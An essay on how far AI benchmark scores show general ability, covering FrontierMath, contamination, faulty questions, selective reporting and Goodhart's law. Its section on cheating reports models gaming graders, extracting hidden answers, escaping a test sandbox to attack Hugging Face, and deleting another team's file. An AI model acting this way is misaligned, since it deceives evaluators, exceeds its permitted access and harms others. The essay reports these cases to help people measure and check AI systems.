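In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), Radford, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI speculated that a large enough model would learn tasks such as translation simply because doing so helps it predict the next word. A year later, Brown, Mann and colleagues, also at OpenAI, put this idea to a strong test in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). They gave GPT-3 a wide range of tasks, with at most a few dozen worked examples in the prompt and no further training.

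GPT-3 got 88% of the Winograd sentences right without seeing any examples, close to the score of the specially trained system, though some of the sentences had leaked into its training text. It also translated between languages, and it answered trivia questions about as well as systems trained for the purpose. It added three-digit numbers correctly about 80% of the time, but got only about a quarter of four-digit sums right.

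On SuperGLUE, GPT-3 scored 71.8 while the best specially trained system scored 89, yet GPT-3 was the more general of the two. Over the next few years, developers improved models like GPT-3, partly by training them to follow instructions, until a single model could do work that had previously required separate programs for translating, summarising, classifying text and writing code.

### From exam questions to open problems

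The most striking recent case is FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of original problems by expert mathematicians. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and Tier 4 is the hardest part. When the collection appeared in November 2024, the mathematician Terence Tao expected its hardest problems to remain beyond AI for at least several years. In July 2025, the best model solved 6.3% of Tier 4 and most leading models solved none of it, according to *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025). GPT-5 Pro later reached 13% and GPT-5.4 Pro 38%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. By September 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 83.0% and GPT-6 Astra 97.6%, or all but one of 41 problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

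Part of that rise may have come from corrections to the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a revision in June 2026 that corrected 12 of the 50 problems in Tier 4 and removed another 7. A model is unlikely to get credit for a problem whose official answer is wrong, so earlier models may have been somewhat better than their scores suggested. OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath and could see 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems with their solutions. But Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* found that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it could not. With so few problems, the gap may be due to chance, but it is no sign that the model had memorised answers.

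The best evidence that the score reflected real mathematical ability came from problems that had no known answer to memorise. In August 2026 an early version of Astra produced the results in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which range from high-dimensional geometry to lattice cryptography. Finding the solutions cost about $2,000 in computing at OpenAI's prices for an existing model. Astra also helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by at most 186, down from the previous record of 240.

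A newer OpenAI model, which began training on August 28, settled the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, by proving that the standard equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time. On October 6, OpenAI published 722 papers by the model on 372 problems, out of about 4,000 it had attempted, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts full solutions at 63% of the 372 and solutions of special cases at another 27%. Only 21% were counterexamples, which a machine might find by trying many possibilities, and most of the rest were general proofs. Five months earlier, in May, the mathematician Daniel Litt had called OpenAI's disproof of Paul Erdős's unit-distance conjecture the only interesting result that AI had produced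 on its own. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?*, which quotes Litt, treats new scientific or mathematical knowledge as the highest standard that many people had set for AI, and the October papers contain hundreds of new mathematical results.

Even within mathematics, however, a near-perfect score on one test did not guarantee a high score on another. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AIs 68 open problems posed by Erdős, with a budget of $300 for each. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems, or 3%. Bloom had picked them for difficulty and interest from 652 that were still open, but someone who knew only the 97.6% score might still have expected a much better result.

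### How far the success reached beyond mathematics

Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in many other fields, but very unevenly. OpenAI reports a rise from 22.4% to 64.6% on Terminal-Bench Science and from 18.1% to 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work. Astra's result for reading printed string quartet music rose from 0.19 to 0.84 out of 1. But it rose only from 59.9% to 60.3% on LifeSciBench and from 72.7% to 74.1% on the programming test DeepSWE. The average gain is also uncertain, because Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Astra 6 more points than Sol on its broad Intelligence Index, while OpenAI's launch table shows a difference of 0.3 on the same index.

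These gains do not show that skill at mathematics spilled over into office work. OpenAI says it also trained Astra specifically for professional environments, which would raise those scores by itself. Office work can also improve while mathematics scores stay the same. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, both scored 87.8% on Tier 4, but the successor scored 31.4% on AutomationBench, up from 17.4%. In September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's index of mathematical ability, but it scored 164 on the index for software engineering, behind Fable 5.1 at 167.

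Less is known about the model behind the October results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives no test scores from other fields. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, argues that the model could be a real step towards AGI or could have "no generality whatsoever". In the second case, it would be a clever use of artificial training data and Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Mathematics is unusually well suited to that kind of training because every correct proof can be rewarded automatically.

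Marcus also complained that nobody knew the failure rate, but OpenAI gave the number of attempts, and the model made no publishable progress on about nine problems in ten. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, adds that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, so an elaborate harness is unlikely to explain them. The training might explain them, but OpenAI has not described it. Until outsiders can try the model on other work, Marcus is right that we can learn little from the release about what the model can do outside mathematics.

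A separate complaint is that the theorems have no use. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knows of no direct practical application for any of the October results, but expects that people who understood the new ideas would eventually find some. Usefulness affects the value of the work but has little to do with how general the model is, since either a purely mathematical machine or a very versatile one could prove useful or useless theorems.

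### What separates the cases

| Success | Did developers build or train the system for the test? | Variety of tasks | What the system could do elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, chess | Yes, down to the chips | One game | Nothing |
| AlphaGo, Go | Yes | One game | Nothing, though AlphaZero's method learned two more games |
| ImageNet networks | Yes | One task, 1,000 categories | Other image recognition, after retraining |
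| GLUE and SuperGLUE winners | In the last stage only | Nine language tasks, then eight | Other language tasks, after retraining |
| Winograd winner | In the last stage only | One kind of puzzle | Little that was reliable |
| GPT-3 on many language tasks | No | Dozens of tasks | New language tasks with no retraining, of mixed quality |
| GPT-6 Astra, FrontierMath | OpenAI has not said how far | Most branches of mathematics | Open problems, programming, science and office work, unevenly |

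A high benchmark score seems to be the best sign of wider ability when the system wasn't trained specifically for that kind of test. The two routes to about 90% on the Winograd sentences, with and without special training on similar sentences, come close to a controlled comparison. GPT-3 had no such training, so its score was harder to explain without some broader skill with language, and its results on other tasks supported that explanation.

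A high average score across varied tasks doesn't necessarily show broad ability. GLUE had nine tasks, but developers could train for each in turn, and nine narrow skills can produce the same average as one broad skill. Variety is more informative when nobody knows in advance which tasks will come up, as with the open problems in mathematics.

Companies now train their models on mathematics deliberately, so GPT-6 Astra's FrontierMath score is not a by-product in the way that GPT-3's arithmetic was. The model does have wider abilities, though. Training a model on a benchmark's subject makes its score weaker evidence of general ability, but it doesn't show that the model lacks that ability.

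### Turning the cases into a rate

None of the seven winners was generally intelligent. Even Astra's successor fell short when Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to turn seven out of seven into a probability. It adds one imaginary case of each outcome to avoid false certainty, which gives an 8/9, or 89%, chance that a system without general intelligence will also pass the next famous test. If a generally intelligent system were certain to pass, the likelihood ratio would be 9/8, or 1.125, the same as in the invented example of targeted training. On its own, then, the news that an AI has passed a famous test should change a reader's belief about whether it is generally intelligent very little.

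That rate applies when a whole field works on a test for years. A given system's chance of passing without general intelligence can be far lower. All six entrants to the Winograd competition, for example, failed. If a system passes a test soon after the test appears, and nobody had prepared the system for it, the ratio should be much higher than 1.125.

A weaker standard than general intelligence is useful ability well outside the test without retraining. Only two of the seven systems, GPT-3 and GPT-6 Astra, met it. Laplace's rule of succession puts the rate at 33%, but with so few cases, anything from about 11% to 60% is plausible.

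Even that range is too narrow, because these cases are not a random sample. They are famous, several of them because they disappointed people. Tests that no machine has passed are missing, and including them would lower the estimate of how often systems without general intelligence succeed. The share of systems with wider ability also depends on who makes the list. Kocijan and colleagues mention checkers and the chatbot Eugene Goostman, a supposed winner of the Turing test, and adding those two would lower the share to two in nine. Counting translation, trivia and programming as separate successes for language models would raise it.

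The seven cases are also not independent. GLUE, the Winograd schemas and GPT-3 all involve models that learned from large amounts of text, and Deep Blue and AlphaGo both rely on search. Both cases of wide ability are large language models, so the history can't fully separate the effect of succeeding on a test the system wasn't built to pass from the effect of training on much of the internet. Separating them would take a system trained in a quite different way that did well on a test nobody had aimed it at.

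## Checking whether the score is sound

A reader needs to know whether a score is right before deciding how much it should change anyone's mind. The questions may have leaked, some of the official answers may be wrong, or the system may have cheated. Luck or generous test conditions may also partly explain the score. Some of these problems lower scores instead of raising them.

| Check, in order | Sign of trouble | Usual effect on the score |
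|---|---|---|
| Contamination | The system does worse on fresh or reworded questions, or can recite the originals | Too high |
| Faulty questions and scoring | Experts reject the official answers, or strong systems keep failing the same questions | Too low |
| Cheating | Records of the test contain looked-up answers or tricks on the marking program | Too high, or too low if evaluators fail every run that contains cheating |
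| Uncertainty and conditions | The developer gives no margin of error, number of attempts, cost or harness | Either |

### Contamination

A developer can search its training data for test questions. *IronLLM* (2026), which describes a small language model, uses two common methods. One looks for sequences of five words that a training document shares with a test question, and gives rare sequences more weight. The other converts texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then looks for close matches, which can catch reworded questions. When the developers scored the model only on questions without a match, its results on most benchmarks hardly changed.

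Outsiders rarely have a model's training data, so they look for signs in its behaviour that it has memorised the test. They can measure how predictable a test's exact wording is to a model, or plant a unique string of characters in a file and see whether a model later reproduces it, as Xiao and Cheng (2026) explain in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*. They can also hide part of a question and ask the model to fill it in. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tried this with the answer options of multiple-choice questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 guessed the hidden option correctly much more often on established benchmarks than on newly generated problems, as expected if they had seen the older tests in training. But they sometimes guessed correctly on the new problems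 too, perhaps because the options followed a pattern, so a correct guess doesn't prove that a model has memorised the question.

Finding leaked questions doesn't show how much they raised the score. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy, 2026) examined 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, and classed 13.8% as contaminated. It estimates that this contamination raised accuracy by 3.0 to 5.4 percentage points, depending on the category. Philosophy had the highest contamination rate, at 66.7%, but the rates for single subjects are less reliable because the sample averages only about nine questions per subject.

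The overall share of leaked questions limits how much leaks can inflate a score. Suppose a model scores 90% on a test in which 13.8% of the questions had leaked. Even if it answered every leaked question correctly from memory, those questions account for only 13.8 points. The other 76.2 points must come from the 86.2% of questions that hadn't leaked, so the model got at least 88% of those right. This estimate holds only if the search found nearly all the leaks, and a search that matches words can miss reworded copies.

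The most direct check is to write new questions of the same kind and test the system again. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) did this for ImageNet in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*. They repeated the original procedure as closely as they could, from collecting photographs online to paying workers to confirm what was in them. Networks scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs. The drop probably came mostly from slightly harder photographs rather than from years of tuning networks to the original test. The networks stayed in nearly the same order, and those that led on the old test led by even more on the new one. The researchers also made a version of the new test using only the photographs whose labels the workers agreed on most, and the networks scored about 2 points higher on it than on the original.

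GSM1k, from 2024, did the same for GSM8K, the collection of school mathematics problems. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI had people write 1,205 new problems without help from language models and matched them to the old ones in difficulty. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems (13 in the first version of the paper), though the leading models of the time hardly dropped. Models that were more likely to reproduce the text of the old problems also tended to drop further, which suggests that memorization was part of the cause.

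In their own, much larger study, Xiao and Cheng took published results for 47 language models on four benchmarks, including GSM8K and MMLU, and compared each model's accuracy on the original questions with its accuracy on reworded versions. A model that has memorised a question should do better on the original wording. To test the method, they applied it to models that other researchers had deliberately trained on the test questions. After a correction for changes in difficulty, these models did 18.7 points better on the originals, while two models trained only on legitimate practice material showed no advantage. The correction matters because rewording can make questions harder. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the best ending for a short passage, this lowered the scores of even models that hadn't trained on the test questions by about 21 points.

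The typical advantage among the 47 public models was zero, and the largest was 16.4 points, for Qwen1.5-110B-Chat on GSM8K. No public model moved more than three places when Xiao and Cheng ranked them on the reworded questions. A deliberately contaminated model fell 17 places on GSM8K, so similar contamination in a public model would have stood out.

The study's title says that contamination inflates scores, which goes a little beyond this evidence, because the clear inflation was in the models that researchers had contaminated on purpose. The method measures each model against Llama 2, so it would miss any inflation that Llama 2 shares. All 47 models date from 2024 or earlier. The result is more reassuring for someone who wants to know which of two older models is better than for someone who cares about the score itself. Reworded questions can also miss contamination, since a model may have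 trained on reworded copies. When Xiao and Cheng looked at models contaminated in that way, only newly written questions revealed the contamination.

Newer models certainly remember parts of some benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bugs from open-source Python projects. The system is given a description of the bug and the code before it was fixed, and has to write a fix that passes hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an experiment in which GPT-5 questioned three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes or exact details of the task descriptions. Given only a task's ID number, Google's Gemini 3 Flash recalled both the bug and the line of code that fixed it.

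### Faulty questions and scoring

OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 because answers had leaked and because many of the tasks were unfair. It had at least six software engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks.

The most common fault, in 35.5% of these tasks, was a hidden test that accepted only one way of writing the fix. One test required a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the task description, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description. One task described a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests came from a fix that covered three bugs.

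The audit covered tasks that a strong model kept failing, so its 59.4% flaw rate is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. But even if all the other tasks are sound, 82 of the 500, or 16%, are flawed. If passing those 82 requires inside knowledge, a system without it could score at most 83.6%, compared with the record at the time of 80.9%.

The last few points of the score are very hard to interpret. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the task description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced it. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, and the record had risen by 6 points in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. A gain of that size could have come from better programming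 or just from better memory.

OpenAI's verdict warrants some caution because the company competes on this benchmark. But OpenAI also created SWE-bench Verified, and some of the evidence it published counts against its own model. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page also labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder signs of leaked answers and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory.

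When several strong systems stop improving well short of 100% and fail on the same items, the questions may be faulty. People can easily mistake this pattern for a limit of AI. Even specialists get answers wrong when the questions are hard enough, as Epoch AI's corrections to FrontierMath show. Anyone citing a failure as evidence against a system should first look at some of the failed questions.

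### Cheating by the system

An AI agent that can run programs or search the web may find the answer online or trick the marking program. Unlike contamination, this happens during the test, so fresh questions don't rule it out.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reviewed its own test records in 2025. In one security task, GPT-4o was supposed to disable a server by exploiting a particular flaw, but it kept sending random data until the server stopped responding. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's o4-mini passed 5 of 498 tasks with code that satisfied the tests but did not properly fix the fault, which added 1 percentage point to its score. Failed attempts at shortcuts were far more common. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, every model tried to guess the secret answer at least once, and none of the guesses worked.

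The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found attempted cheating in every model it examined for *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. The rate ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the study. Asking the models about it helped little, because they described their actions as wrong less than half the time. AISI staff read the records by hand before publishing any score, and as far as they know, no successful cheating has got into their results.

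Models differ far more on the tests in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One of its benchmarks gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and measures the average share of runs in which they cheat. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. At the other end of the 20-model table, Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

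The 62.8% figure for Gemini 3.8 Flash does not mean that the same share of its points on other benchmarks is false. Gray Swan counts some behaviour that would never earn a point elsewhere. In one of Faisal's examples, an agent that had to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file that another team was still using. An exam taken without tools also offers few chances to cheat, and a well-protected marking program can block most attempts, as CAISI's records show. The tracker is still a reason to question some scores more than others. If a model that often cheats does well on a test that lets it run its own code, a reader should want to know whether anyone read the records.

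A low cheating rate isn't a guarantee either. Gray Swan's margins of error are wide, so small differences near the top of the table mean little. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a margin of error from 1.2% to 7.8%. A model might also behave well on ordinary tasks and cheat on the hardest ones. By Faisal's account, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test in July 2026 broke out of their isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to fool the test's automatic scorer.

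The effect of cheating on a score depends on which tasks the model cheats on and how the evaluators score the cheating. Suppose a model can solve 60 of 100 tasks honestly and cheats on 10. If it cheats only on tasks it could have solved, and nobody notices, it still scores 60. If it cheats on 10 it couldn't solve, and half the attempts work, it scores 65. If the evaluators catch it cheating on 10 it could have solved and mark them all as failures, it scores 50.

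An extreme case is METR's (2026) test of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model that METR had tested in its standard harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR usually measures the length of task that a model completes half the time. This came out at 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Leaving out the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR trusts none of these figures. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other scores that OpenAI had shared to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. It seems right to set aside a score that fails a check this badly, so neither 11.3 nor 270 hours should change a reader's beliefs much.

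### Uncertainty and test conditions

Even with sound questions and an honest system, a score depends partly on which questions happened to be in the test. A 95% confidence interval expresses this as a range, calculated by a method that would include the true value about 95% of the time. If a system gets a fraction *p* of *n* questions right, the usual approximation is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

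For 80 correct answers out of 100, the standard error is 0.04, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 72% to 88%. For 800 correct out of 1,000, the interval is about a third as wide, from 77.5% to 82.5%.

Now suppose another system gets 85 of the 100 questions right. If the two results are treated as independent, the 5-point difference has an interval from about −5 to +15, so the second system may be no better than the first. A reader who can see the results for each question can usually narrow this interval, because both systems faced the same easy and hard questions. The comparison then depends only on the questions that one system got right and the other got wrong.

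The simple formula is unreliable for scores near 0% or 100%. GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of the 41 problems in Tier 4 of FrontierMath, and the formula puts the top of the range above 100%. Wilson's method, which statisticians prefer in such cases, gives a range of about 87% to 99.6%. So a system with a score of 97.6% on this test could still fail about one in eight similar problems.

These ranges assume that the questions are drawn independently from a larger supply, which they often aren't. All 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from just 12 software projects, so a system that knows one of those projects well could gain on many tasks, and the true margin of error is wider than the formula suggests. The formula also leaves out errors from leaks, faulty marking or cheating, so a large contaminated test gives a narrow range around the wrong score.

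Benchmark developers often leave these checks to the reader. Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 articles from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, narrowed them with keywords and a language model, and had 29 experts review the 445 that presented new or substantially changed benchmarks. Only 16.0% of those 445 used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, while 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity. These percentages are approximate, because when two people independently reviewed 46 of the papers, their average agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

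The number of attempts can matter more than the margin of error. For example, a system with a 40% chance of solving a problem on each attempt would solve it 92% of the time if it had five independent attempts and needed only one success. The 92% figure is fair for a mathematician whose software can check each proof and discard the bad ones, but very misleading for someone who will ask a question once and can't check the answer.

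A score also depends on the budget, because more money buys more attempts or longer reasoning. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored 3% on FrontierMath Erdős at $300 a problem, and it might have solved more with ten times as much.

Changes of harness, which mattered so much in Lewis's experiment, can also distort comparisons over time. Epoch AI made major changes to its SWE-bench Verified harness in February 2026. If it scored one model that January and another that March, part of the difference may come from the harness, unless it has since rerun the first model.

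### What a clean score establishes

If a system's score of 80% on a test passes all these checks, it is evidence that the system will get 80% of new questions of the same kind right under the same conditions, give or take the margin of error.

"The same kind" can mean something very narrow. The new ImageNet test sets all came from one pool of photographs and differed mainly in how strongly the workers had agreed on the labels, yet average accuracy was about 14 points lower on the hardest set than on the easiest. If such a small change in how people choose photographs matters that much, a clean score on school mathematics isn't reliable evidence of ability in university mathematics, let alone office work.

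## Correcting for chosen benchmarks and targeted training

A score can pass all these checks and still exaggerate how much a model has improved in general. The developer may have published the best of many results, or may have trained the model for the kind of task in the test. Readers can correct for both only roughly, because developers rarely reveal everything they tried.

### Publishing the best result

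In an invented example, a developer tests a model on ten benchmarks of 100 questions each, and the model's true success rate on all of them is 80%. Each score has a standard error of 4 points, so luck will put some scores above 80% and others below. If the developer accurately reports only the highest score, that score will be about 86% on average.

The bias depends on how many results the developer could choose from. If *n* results have independent, normally distributed errors of the same size, the highest lies above the true level by an average of

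$$a_n = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \; n\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx$$

standard errors. Here φ(x) is the height of the standard normal curve at x, and Φ(x) is the probability that a single result falls below x. Any of the *n* results can be the highest, and the other *n* − 1 must then fall below it.

| Results to choose from | Average bias, in standard errors | With a standard error of 4 points |
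|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 6.2 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 8.0 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 9.0 points |

The bias grows slowly with the number of results a developer can choose from, so whether it chose at all matters more than whether it chose from ten or fifty. The bias is also smaller when the results share some of the same random error, for example because ten versions of a model all answered the same questions.

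Developers can choose between versions of a model in the same way. On Chatbot Arena, a website run by LMArena, visitors see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores, and a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed 2 million of these contests and found that some companies tested many versions privately and published only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to Llama 4's release, and another 16 on the site's separate vision leaderboard.

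To test how much a company could gain by withdrawing lower scores, the researchers secretly entered the same small model twice. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that the difference is ordinary noise because the margins of error overlap. That is correct, since the margins imply a standard error of about 11 points, and two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average. But a company that could withdraw the lower score would still gain four places from that noise, at least until new votes corrected it.

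The two sides also disagree about the size of the gain. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, a company with 20 versions gains about 50 points, although their summary of the same results gives 100 points for ten versions. LMArena objects that they chose the spread between versions arbitrarily, and puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. To gain 100 points from ten versions, the scores would need a standard deviation of 65 points, while a gain of 11 points from 50 versions requires only 5. With 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, the standard error is about 6 points, so LMArena's figure looks about right if the scores differ only by luck.

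Versions can also differ in quality. When the researchers entered two different versions of a larger model, they scored 1,059 and 1,097, a wider gap than luck would usually produce. LMArena sees no harm in a company choosing the version that scores best, because it thinks a good benchmark should help a company find its best model. That is a fair defence of the ranking as a record of what voters like, but a weaker one of the ranking as a measure of general progress, since the version voters like best may not be the most capable.

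Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models, and LMArena was defending its own product. They agree on part of the remedy. Singh and colleagues want the site to publish every result permanently and to limit each company to perhaps three private versions at a time. LMArena has not accepted that, but it promised that if a company tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had collected 2,000 fresh votes.

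Critics of AI can choose results too. A model that answers 99% of simple questions correctly has a 63% chance of getting at least one wrong in a hundred. Someone who tries a hundred questions and posts only the one embarrassing failure is selecting results as the developer with ten benchmarks did, except that this selection makes the model look worse instead of better.

### Tests chosen because machines fail them

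Benchmark makers usually want tasks that current systems can't do, because a test that every system passes can't rank them. This makes the first scores low whatever the state of AI, and likely to rise.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a benchmark maker has 1,000 candidate tasks. A leading model has a 90% chance of solving each task in the easier half and a 10% chance of solving each task in the harder half. The maker runs the model once on every task and keeps only the tasks it fails, about 50 easier ones and 450 harder ones. The model's score on the new benchmark therefore starts at zero. If the same model tries again without any improvement, it will solve about 45 tasks from each group and score about 18%.

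A rival model with the same average ability, but with strengths unrelated to the first model's, would score about 50%, because the maker removed only the tasks that suited the first model. A reader who saw scores of 0% and 50% might mistake the rival for a breakthrough.

Tasks that a model fails today may also be only slightly too hard for it. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, divided the tasks in a simulated online shop into easier and harder groups by how well a small language model did on them. The model first scored 17.4% on the harder group, then 77.5% after training on the easier group alone.

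A low first score is very weak evidence against a system, because anyone who knew how the makers had chosen the tasks should have expected it. The choice of tasks also explains some of the speed of later gains, but not how high scores eventually rise. GPT-6 Astra's score on FrontierMath, for example, still required solving nearly all the problems.

### Goodhart's law

Once a benchmark becomes well known, developers start to train for it. The usual warning about this is Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control.

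*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. In the regressional form, a measure equals the goal plus some noise, so picking the highest values also favors noise that happens to raise them. Picking the best of ten benchmark scores has this effect, as does selecting on any imperfect measure. In the extremal form, a relationship that holds over the usual range fails outside it, just as a wind gauge may read too low in a storm stronger than it was designed for. Higher scores on SWE-bench Verified were a fair sign of better programming until most of the tasks left to solve were faulty.

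The causal form occurs when someone acts on a measure and changes how it relates to other things. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a teacher who coaches students in general test-taking skills. Scores on two tests may both rise, but the correlation between them will probably weaken. The adversarial form involves someone whose aims differ from those of whoever chose the measure. According to a well-known and possibly untrue story, the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras. A company that wants to top a leaderboard has a similar incentive, though most companies presumably want a better model as well.

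Goodhart's law doesn't specify how much damage targeting a measure does. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak version, in which pushing the measure too far does nothing for the goal, from a strong one, in which it harms the goal. They prove that which version applies depends on how often the gap between measure and goal is extreme. If very large gaps are fairly common, heavy optimisation tends to lead to them, which can harm the goal.

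### How developers train for a kind of test

The simplest method is to train on material that resembles the test. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all Chatbot Arena data, which shows what visitors to the site ask. The researchers then trained three copies of a small model on different mixtures of data and tested them on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from the site. In this test, another language model compares each answer with one from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

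| Share of training data from the Arena | Wins on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a test of academic subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The wins more than doubled while the MMLU score fell slightly, which looks like the weak form of Goodhart's law. LMArena points out that no people voted in this experiment, so it doesn't show that scores on the Arena itself would double. Singh and colleagues had used ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with the Arena's. But Goodhart's law applies to that correlation too. It came from models that mostly hadn't been trained for ArenaHard in this way, so it may not hold for a model that was.

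A developer with too few real examples can have a language model write thousands of synthetic questions in the style of the test, or write solutions, and then discard any that fail an automatic check. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, used a large model to solve mathematics problems step by step, kept only the solutions with the right final answer, and trained a smaller model to imitate them. Synthetic questions need not copy anything in the test, so a search for contamination may find nothing even if the developer had them written with the test in mind.

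Reinforcement learning needs no worked solutions. The model attempts a task many times in an environment, such as a simulated shop or a set of programming problems, which rewards success automatically. One common method, GRPO, compares each attempt with the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

R is the reward for an attempt, and A determines how strongly the training makes that attempt more or less likely in future. If 4 of 16 attempts at a problem succeed and each success earns a reward of 1, A is +1.73 for a success and −0.58 for a failure. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeated this for 200 rounds of 512 problems each, about 1.6 million attempts in all.

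Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Paying Less Generalization Tax* that good training environments are expensive to build. Developers can therefore include only a limited number of them. If a company builds one that resembles a famous benchmark, the model will get a lot of practice at that kind of task and perhaps none at many others.

Developers can also tune a model to a benchmark without adding similar tasks to its training data. They can change the proportions of subjects in that data, or save many versions of the model during training and release the one that scores best on the benchmark.

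### Separating general progress from targeted gains

A rise in a score can be treated as the sum of three parts:

$$S = G + T + N$$

G is the improvement in general ability, T is the gain from training aimed at this kind of test, and N is noise. This adds one term to the model that Manheim and Garrabrant use for the regressional form of Goodhart's law. If the three parts are independent and normally distributed, the best estimate of general improvement rises by the following fraction of a point for every point in the score:

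$$b = \frac{\text{Var}(G)}{\text{Var}(G) + \text{Var}(T) + \text{Var}(N)}$$

The variance of each part measures how much it differs from one announcement to the next. In an invented example, general ability has a variance of 1 and noise has a variance of 0.25. If nobody targets the test, the variance of T is 0, and a one-point rise implies 1/1.25 = 0.8 points of general ability. If the variance of T is 2, the same rise implies only 1/3.25, or about 0.31 points.

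These fractions apply to the part of a rise that the reader didn't expect. Suppose a reader expects 1 point of general improvement and 2 points of targeted gain. A rise of 3 points matches that expectation, so the estimate of general improvement stays at 1. A rise of 4 points increases it to 1.31.

The assumption of independence is the doubtful part. It implies that a point gained through targeted training reveals nothing about performance on other tasks. If a fraction λ of every targeted point is also a gain in general ability, the formula becomes

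$$b = \frac{\text{Var}(G) + \lambda\,\text{Var}(T)}{\text{Var}(G) + \text{Var}(T) + \text{Var}(N)}$$

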